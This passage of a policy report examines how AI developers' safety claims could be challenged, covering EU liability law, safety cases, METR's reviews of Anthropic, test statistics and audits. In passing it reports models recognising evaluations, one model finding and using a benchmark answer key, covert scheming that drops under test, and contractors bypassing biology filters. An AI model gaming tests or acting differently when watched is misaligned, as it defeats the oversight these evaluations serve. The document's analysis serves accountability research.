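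Her documents should make the claim plausible, so the court could order the developer to disclose its medication tests for that version and any reports of similar errors. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If kidney failure is a typical result of such an overdose, the court also presumes causation. If the developer discloses everything but the files don't explain the answer, her lawyer can use the presumption for complex cases. Under the directive's recitals, she can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI works. The developer could still win by proving, for example, that her kidneys had failed before she took the painkiller.

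The developer would probably also argue that bad advice is information and that the directive covers only products. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive's recitals also exclude information as such. The patient could reply that the chatbot is software and that its faulty operation produced the advice. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have not settled the point.

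The directive would be less useful for testing claims about weapons. It applies only after someone has suffered harm, and only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost personal data. A victim of an attack would have to connect the attack to a defect in the model. The attacker's actions would not automatically excuse the developer, but the developer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. That defence might succeed because hidden capabilities are hard to detect.

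A claimant could also try to use the AI Act in court. If the Commission found that a developer had breached Article 55, she could argue that the developer had broken a mandatory safety rule and ask the court to presume a defect. The developer would reply that Article 55 regulates how a company manages risk and does not set a safety standard for the product. Either way, the records the Code requires would be an obvious target for a disclosure order.

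### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. If a country is late, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and in some cases the claimant can seek compensation from the state. Products on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules. Because developers update their models often, courts may have to decide when an update creates a new product.

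The effects of the presumptions will also vary by country. German courts normally require a judge to be fully convinced of a fact, so a claimant who only has to show that a defect is "likely" gains a great deal. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the same wording may add little there. To defeat a presumption in Germany, a company normally has to prove the opposite, as under North Dakota's rule.

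The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have covered some harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination, and would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did or failed to do. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

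Under that proposal, a person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her could have asked the company for evidence before suing. If the company refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, as long as she had enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Under the product directive, she has to sue first, unless national law lets her get the evidence earlier.

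## Safety cases as an answer to a challenge

A safety case is a step-by-step argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer that had to answer a challenge with one would need to explain how its test results support its claim, instead of handing over thousands of logs for an official to interpret. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. AI developers now publish similar documents, and outside reviewers have begun to dispute individual claims in them, though mostly on terms the developers set.

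### From a claim to its evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, companies in energy, chemicals and transport had mostly shown a design was safe by following fixed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system.

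*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer has to explain why passing its tests makes the risk acceptable, so a list of passed tests is not a safety case. Readers of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them.

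In their illustration, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The case covers a year of improvements to prompting and supporting software, and some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. An expiry rule like this would help with findings that are out of date because the model has changed. Buhl and colleagues stress that their sketch shows only what a case might look like, and that a real one built this way might not be good enough.

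The invented developer's claim that its model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon needs a scope and a definition before anyone can argue for it. Suppose the developer limits it to one version of the model, sold through its own service with the filters on. It defines "meaningful help" as raising a novice's chance of producing a workable laboratory plan by ten percentage points or more. Its safety case might then look like this:

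| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | This version gives novices no meaningful help | Sub-claims A to D together |
| A | The version tested is the version on sale | Release records |
| B | Novices who used the model planned no better than novices who didn't | The study of twelve people |
| C | The participants were typical novices | Recruitment records |
| D | The task covered the steps where novices usually fail | A biologist's opinion of the task |

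The argument is that if people like those in the study got no help from the same model with the work that matters, other novices won't either. It depends on all four sub-claims. It also assumes that planning is a good stand-in for laboratory work, and an honest developer would state that assumption.

This layout makes the weakness of B obvious. If two of the six people in each group produced a workable plan, the result would still be compatible with the model raising the success rate by more than 40 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point rise, the developer would need about 275 people in each group. If "meaningful" meant twenty points, about 70 would be enough. The definition of "meaningful" therefore largely determines how large and expensive the study must be.

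Outsiders can't currently check sub-claim A. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a company can confirm that the system an auditor tested is the one they are using, or that the record of the test is complete. She contrasts this with operating systems whose components have hash values, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if the file does. A developer could record a hash value for the model it tested, but an official would still need a way to confirm that the developer was using the same file to serve customers.

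### Two defeaters and what would answer them

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one step of the case. For example, a challenger might say that the test subjects were not typical novices. Suppose the twelve were the developer's own engineers, and eight had studied biology. People who could already write a decent plan had little to gain from the model, so the results could be equal even if the model greatly helps beginners. This defeater applies only to sub-claim C. Recruitment records showing that nobody had laboratory training would answer it. If the records confirm the problem, reanalyzing the results of the four real beginners won't help, because four people are too few. The developer would have to repeat the study with suitable participants or limit its claim to people with some training.

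The virologist's memo provides another defeater. She found that the model corrected two serious errors in a protocol, but the study's participants wrote plans from scratch. The model may help most when a novice has a faulty protocol and can't see what is wrong with it. If so, the study's task left out an important step and D fails. The developer could answer with an experiment in which novices try to repair flawed protocols for a harmless organism, with and without the model. Citing the original study would not answer the defeater, because none of its participants had a flawed protocol to repair.

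The two defeaters require very different things of a challenger. The memo required an expert and a model that would discuss the protocol. Anyone who read a description of the participants could raise the objection about novices, without any evidence about the model. Philosophers call this an "undercutting" defeater because it undermines the evidence's support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. A published safety case would therefore ease the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe, in which a party needs the evidence in order to ask for it. But people can raise such doubts endlessly, and the developer can't run a new study for each one.

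Anthropic has faced a real defeater to a claim about biology safeguards. A blocking rate protects the public only if dangerous requests pass through the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found the platforms on which contractors rate its models had been running without biology filters. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

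A tip in April revealed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no filter blocking biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A better test of the filters would not have revealed either failure, because the fault lay in which routes to the model the filters covered. A safety case that listed every route would at least have given a reviewer a list to compare with the company's access records.

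### The proposals to put the burden on developers

One early argument for shifting the burden of proof to developers was that outside testing places it on the testers, who know far less about the model than the developer does. If a small team looks for dangerous abilities and finds none, people tend to treat the model as safe. Supporters of the shift wanted developers to provide the evidence, which a government or government-approved body would review.

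*Affirmative safety* (2024) turns this into a system of regulation. The regulator lists the risks of concern and sets a limit for each, and the developer must show that its activities stay below the limits. The approach is modelled on nuclear regulation, which requires evidence that a reactor's core will likely be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Developers could use evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about their own security and emergency planning. To test the evidence itself, the paper suggests that a developer claiming to read a model's internal reasoning should have to tell deceptive models from honest ones when their outputs are identical. The paper acknowledges that research on the inner workings of AI models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

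For biological weapons, the paper's example of a limit is a risk of 1 in 100,000. The regulator would have to specify the time period for that limit, and the developer would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how many of them the model would help, and how many of those would succeed. Even a perfect study of novices would inform only part of that calculation. Nuclear engineers can at least draw on long records of how often pumps and valves fail.

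Buhl and colleagues initially ask only that developers start writing and sharing safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Their most useful point for a challenger is that a safety case must also justify the thresholds in a developer's published safety framework, which sets out what the company will do if a model crosses them. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why 80% is the right warning line for its test of hands-on biological knowledge, as well as report whether Astra fell above or below it.

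The Future of Life Institute has gone further and recommended licences for the most advanced systems. The developer would have to prove that a system is suitable for release.

Much of what followed was voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their safety frameworks. But Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release.

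### Whether a demand for proof is a ban

Critics of these proposals object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, or even knows what such a proof would look like, so a duty to prove safety would in effect ban AI development. Some also worry that strict rules would stop a careful company and let a careless one take the lead.

The usual reply is that developers have to provide evidence that meets a set standard. Drug makers don't prove that a drug is harmless before the FDA approves it. British safety law similarly requires a company to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The company may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Someone in the company then has to accept the remaining risk.

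This reply works only if developers can meet the standard. They could recruit 550 people to test for a ten-point effect, but they probably could not show that the risk of an attack is below 1 in 100,000. A law that made release depend on showing this would act much like a ban until methods improved, so the critics are right about some versions of the idea.

Critics who worry about a ban have a weaker case against a challenge to a single claim, because a developer that fails the challenge must withdraw the claim but can keep selling the model. The hypothetical developer could still say, "We tested twelve people, found no difference, and can't rule out a large effect." The worry about a ban would apply again if a government allowed a model's release only because of the original, stronger claim.

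### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had failed to deal with the danger that destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking close to a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

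Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after some thirty years of flying. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He also criticised QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, for supporting the work without checking it properly. A developer that believes its model is harmless could also treat its safety case as paperwork, and hiring an outside reviewer would not necessarily prevent this.

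Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues fear that AI researchers may fall into it by accident. Their main criticism is that work on AI safety cases usually begins when the model is finished, and the developer then argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe, by contrast, rests on careful decisions engineers made from the first design onwards, and tests are only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how AI safety cases are constructed. In one template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why those results are enough.

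Their own example covers biological and other weapons and adds evidence from every stage of a model's lifecycle. The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, trains the model to withhold any it still learns, limits who can use the model, and monitors it after release. Most of the results are placeholders such as "X%", so the example shows how to organise a safety case but not whether any developer could complete one.

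This criticism matters for the invented claim because the developer relies on one study. Records showing that the developer had removed hazardous biology from the training data would be evidence that doesn't depend on the study's twelve volunteers. They wouldn't settle the matter, since a capable model might work out some of what was missing. An official who questions one sentence needs only the part of the model's history that bears on it.

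Other critics doubt the method itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing a safety case harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case should consist largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. Buhl and colleagues found few studies of whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

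### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them are the nearest thing in AI to a company defending a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, an unredacted copy and a critical review by Anthropic staff. METR (2025) then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents. Anthropic and METR repeated the process the following spring with a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to change to match the later one.

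The clearest dispute concerned a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, mainly because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff and reported that none of them thought it met the threshold.

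METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey. The lowest answer on the main question was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was close to zero. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer Anthropic hoped for. Five people initially gave an answer that suggested more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

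METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Under the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, those months of later use could not have made up for weak evidence at the outset.

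METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, so it dropped that objection from an updated version of its review. It kept its more serious objections, including one that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research without fully automating it.

By August 2026 the format was closer to a formal safety case. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A list of limitations follows, which in effect gives some of the defeaters to Anthropic's own case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

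*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed both this review and the one in the spring, but it made no redactions to either.

### Inside access and the right to publish

Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions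 were justified. Neely is concerned that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

In November METR published the results of a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work had begun in August, before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers can't tell whether that evidence points more towards 1.3 or 3.

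This access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both of Anthropic's statements could be true, but a reader of the public one would not have known about Anthropic's doubt. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

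### Why a safety case needs someone who can demand an answer

The survey dispute shows how much it helps a challenger when a developer sets out its argument in steps. It is hard to know what to ask a company that says only that a risk is "very low". Once Anthropic had written that the judgment rested mainly on 16 answers, a reviewer could ask for the questions, the answers and the follow-up messages. Similarly, an official challenging the invented developer's sub-claim C could request only the recruitment records, which might fit on one page.

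But METR could ask only because Anthropic let it. Anthropic had no legal deadline, and the spring review took nine weeks from its official start to publication. During the study that ended in October, the company could decline individual requests. When METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate, Anthropic had no obligation to withdraw the claim or run a better survey. Anthropic did cooperate, and it deserves credit for inviting criticism it could have avoided, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

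A British parliamentary committee has since run into this limit. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the unredacted version of METR's November study. He gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), its head for the UK and Ireland wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

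Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that commercial secrets might be a reason not to publish the material, but said they were no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December but mentioned no penalty if Anthropic refused again.

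## How far present tests can support AI safety claims

Even a developer that answers a challenge in full can provide only the evidence that present tests can produce. That evidence could be fairly good for a claim that safeguards block 99% of hazardous biology requests. No existing test comes close to settling whether a model has a hidden aim. The evidence for a claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon falls somewhere in between.

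### The arithmetic of a 99% claim

Suppose every hazardous request has the same chance, p, of getting past the invented developer's safeguards, and the result of one request doesn't affect the next. The safeguards then block n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If the true failure rate were 1%, they would block 100 in a row about 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. The developer needs a run so long that safeguards with a 1% failure rate would rarely get through it. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean no more than 5% of the time, and call the result 95% confidence:

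(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). To support a failure rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 requests with no failures. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers. An outsider who sends 200 requests can't confirm the 99% figure even if the model refuses them all, because 200 refusals only support a failure rate below about 1.5%.

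The developer can still support its claim if some requests get through, but it needs a longer test: 473 requests with one failure, or 628 with two. Planning for only 299 is unwise unless the safeguards are much better than the developer claims. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the claim is correct, but a test of 299 requests will still include at least one failure about 78% of the time.

A developer that fails a test might try again. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1% pass a 299-request test without a failure about one time in twenty, so a developer that runs the test 14 times has a roughly even chance of at least one clean run to publish. An official therefore needs to see every run, including abandoned ones.

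A frontier developer can send a few hundred requests, or even 30,000, at very little cost, but making them resemble the requests the safeguards will have to handle is much harder.

### When the requests are not like real attacks

The calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose the developer writes 30 hazardous questions and rewords each one ten times to get 300 requests. If the safeguards treat all ten versions of a question alike, the developer has effectively run 30 trials, and a result with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

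The mix of requests in the test also matters. Suppose nine in ten real hazardous requests are plainly worded and the safeguards block 99.9% of them, while the other tenth are disguised and the safeguards block only 80%. Overall, about 2.1% get through, so the 99% claim is false. A developer that tested only plainly worded requests would still have about a 74% chance of seeing all 299 blocked. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the result would apply only to plainly worded requests.

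Attackers who adapt cause a deeper problem, because a random sample of requests estimates an average failure rate, while an attacker looks for one wording that works. Each refusal gives her a hint about what to change, and once she succeeds she can reuse the wording or share it. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests on the day of the test could fail almost every time a week later for anyone who has read a forum post containing that wording. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, four widely used chatbots all produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, despite their safeguards.

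A developer can partly deal with this by counting attackers instead of requests. Suppose it hires ten skilled teams, gives each a week to break the safeguards, and all ten fail. By the same formula, with n = 10, the chance of another such team succeeding could still be as high as 26%. The developer would need 299 teams, all failing, to get that below 1%, and the result would apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools. A careful claim would be something like "ten expert teams failed to get through in a week each", which is less impressive than 99% but much easier to defend.

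### Claims about what a model lacks

Better samples do not help with every claim. Seth and Sankarapu, who doubt that tests of a model's behaviour can support high-stakes absence claims, compare such tests with evidence from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model:

| Claim | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or on failures under difficult conditions | Sufficient | Not needed |
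| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden aim | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The 99% figure belongs in the top row, provided the developer specifies the requests and the attackers. The claim about novices is harder to place because it concerns a catastrophic capability. A large enough study would measure how much the model helped novices during the study, but it wouldn't rule out knowledge that the model withheld then and might give to someone else later.

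They call a safety claim "fragile" if it goes beyond its evidence, either because no independent party can repeat the check under comparable conditions or because the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim can still be true. By this definition, the novice claim is fragile even if the model is harmless, because twelve people are too few to support it.

Evidence from inside the model is promising but limited. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios where a model had something to conceal, the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This accuracy is not enough to show that a model never deceives. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms.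 An honest model would produce about as many alarms, so an official could hardly tell the two models apart by the total.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial of such methods. The developer would state a claim that outsiders can test, for example that its model refuses detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer would then supply the refusal rate, a probe that detects such requests, an experiment in which disabling certain components makes the model refuse less, and a comparison showing that the relevant mechanism arose during safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, using minimum standards that the developer did not help set, and would publish the result even if the check failed.

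The simpler checks are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but some of the others are not yet practical on models with 405 billion or more. A trial of the refusal claim would explain how the model refuses but not what else it might do, so it would not settle whether the model has hidden aims.

In the meantime, Seth and Sankarapu want laws to specify what behavioural tests can establish, and to set different standards of proof for measurable limits and for the absence of hidden properties. If their trial fails to make internal evidence reproducible, they want governments to ask developers to substantiate narrower claims. If a law demanded proof that nobody could supply, officials would probably accept weak evidence rather than ban every model.

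The opposing view is that good behavioural tests, combined with safety cases, already give probability bounds that regulators can use, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree when a claim can be broken into measurable parts. For hidden aims and strategic deception, they reply that test results put bounds only on the model's behaviour during the test. Engineers also understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics restricts the conditions aircraft meet, but nobody can yet describe the limits of a frontier model's behaviour in the same way.

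Both sides can be right about different claims, and evidence could help resolve part of the dispute. Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators were routinely detecting models' hidden aims before release without looking inside the models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it has no hidden aim. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) measure this difference as a behaviour's rate under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions that resemble ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points more often outside tests, the real rate is 25%, and the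 claim is false even though the test appeared to confirm it.

An evaluator has to compare a model's behavior in tests directly with its behavior in ordinary use to find out whether they differ. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal a difference, and neither will an average over both conditions. With equal numbers of observations from each, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

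Their procedure, TRACE, starts with one claim, which makes it unusually well suited to a challenge. The auditor:

- writes down the exact claim, the behaviour it concerns, the model version and any threshold
- builds realistic versions of the test tasks, and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them from the originals
- gathers any signs that the model recognised the test, from what it wrote or from its internal activity
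- runs the realistic versions on the same model and removes possible clues one at a time to see which change its behaviour
- rewrites the claim so that it covers only what the evidence supports

A claim that a model can do something usually stands, because the model has done it at least once. A claim about how often the model does something in use usually has to be weakened. If the model suppresses a harmful behaviour in tests, a claim that the behaviour stays below some limit may have to be withdrawn as it applies to ordinary use. If nobody can build a realistic comparison, the claim remains undetermined. The hypothetical developer might end up claiming that "our safeguards blocked 99% of these requests under test conditions", and an official could then ask whether it had tried any other tests.

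Most of the published evidence that Vishwarupe and colleagues audit comes from the developers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the score shows what the model did on BrowseComp but not how well it would research an ordinary user's question.

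Anthropic also found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test and 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These figures show that the model represented something about its situation, but not whether this changed its behavior. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore leave the programming claim undetermined and would suspend any claim about destructive actions in real use until there is a realistic comparison.

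The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. Training models not to scheme reduced their covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced it, so at least part of the improvement depended on the models thinking they were in a test. How much would last in real use is unknown, because a test with that reasoning suppressed still differs from ordinary use. All these audits rely on published reports, and nobody has carried out the full procedure with a frontier developer.

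Vishwarupe and colleagues mainly warn that if only the developer defines "ordinary use", it can choose conditions that suit its claim, and the audit becomes what they call "safety theatre". For a biology safeguard, the developer might choose students asking about coursework, although the claim matters because of a few patient people with bad intentions. They want others to be able to contest the definition, developers to disclose how much of the original test they reran, and independent auditors to take part. They also expect developers to learn which clues auditors look for and train their models accordingly, so auditors would need to keep changing their methods.

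### Reproducibility standards for safety claims

These methods all depend on records that developers often withhold. The same four Oxford researchers address this problem in a second paper, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues' *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). NeurIPS is one of the largest AI research conferences. They argue that researchers in most of machine learning expect more openness for more important results, while in frontier AI safety the most important claims are often the hardest to check. They cite a 2025 index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency and no major developer adequately disclosed whether its test material overlapped with its training data.

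Anyone submitting a paper with such a claim would have to list each safety claim separately, along with the evidence needed to check it, the model version, the test conditions, the filters and other components that were running, and the remaining uncertainty. Numerical claims would need confidence intervals or a similar measure. The 99% figure would then come with the number of requests it was based on, so readers could do the arithmetic themselves.

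How openly the authors share their evidence would determine how much they could claim:

- If publishing the evidence creates no serious risk, they publish enough for others to repeat the test, and can make the claim at full strength.
- If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel examines the evidence. The authors can make a strong but qualified claim, and the panel publishes a statement on whether the evidence supports it.
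- If even a confidential panel can't see the evidence, the claim can appear only as background. It can't support a conclusion that the model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

This answers the usual objection that biological test material is too dangerous to share. Developers could keep material secret, but they would then have to claim less. Authors who chose a more secretive category without a good reason would have to revise the paper or accept a weaker claim, and the conference could reject the paper outright if they acted in bad faith.

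The paper uses an invented submission to show what a panel might contribute. In it, a developer claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The panel accepts the claim within its stated limits but finds that the AI system grading the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the developer left this out of its calculation. An error of that size could easily obscure a failure rate of 1%, so it would matter greatly to the developer.

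Capacity is a problem. The proposed trial would cover at most five papers per review cycle, and five to seven reviewers would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each paper. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had co-written anything with a paper's authors in the previous five years. This rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of experts.

The proposal also doesn't cover system cards that companies post on their own websites. Its supporters reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but developers release models, and governments read about them, without waiting for a conference.

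### What outside auditors could confirm

An auditor could check claims that never go through peer review. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, which differ in how much the auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could confirm | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to several model versions and some internal information | Standard tests revealed no dangerous capability, and stated policies have no glaring gaps | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
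| 2, moderate | At least several months, with deeper access to models, test logs, safety cases and staff | The company ran its tests as described and did not pick out favourable results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models, records and relevant staff | The company has no undisclosed major training runs and is not cutting serious corners | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware |
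| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it has a strong motive to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

To check the 99% claim, auditors at level 1 could send their own requests, with the filters on and off, but would largely take the developer's word about how it ran its own tests. At level 2 they could repeat a sample of those tests and look through the logs for the 13 runs that the developer didn't publish. They would also compare statistical "signatures" of the audited model and the one on sale, which would address Tang's complaint that no outsider can confirm they are the same.

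For the novice claim, level 2 access would probably be enough to show auditors that the claim rests on a study of twelve people. No level of access would give them results from several hundred people, so they would have to report that the evidence doesn't support the claim or run a larger study themselves.

The higher levels mainly protect against a company that deceives its auditors, and do less to expose a model that hides something from its own developer. Auditors at level 3 could study the model's internal workings extensively, but they would use the same immature methods that Seth and Sankarapu describe. Brundage and colleagues accept that, even at that level, the best available training methods could still have unknown weaknesses.

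Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels possibly several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, but expertise and access are harder to obtain than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only if large investments began soon. METR's access inside Anthropic already has some features of level 2.

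### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices by six American AI companies. The accord had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

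Stan points out that the companies have no date by which the auditors must finish. The published deadlines also don't specify how much the auditors will see. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a three-week review at level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, or for a much more thorough one. If the company pays the auditor itself, the audit can't go beyond level 2, because levels 3 and above require someone else to pay.

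## How a challenge procedure for AI claims could work, and the objections to it

Existing challenge procedures differ most in who can start one and in what a company loses if its evidence is weak.

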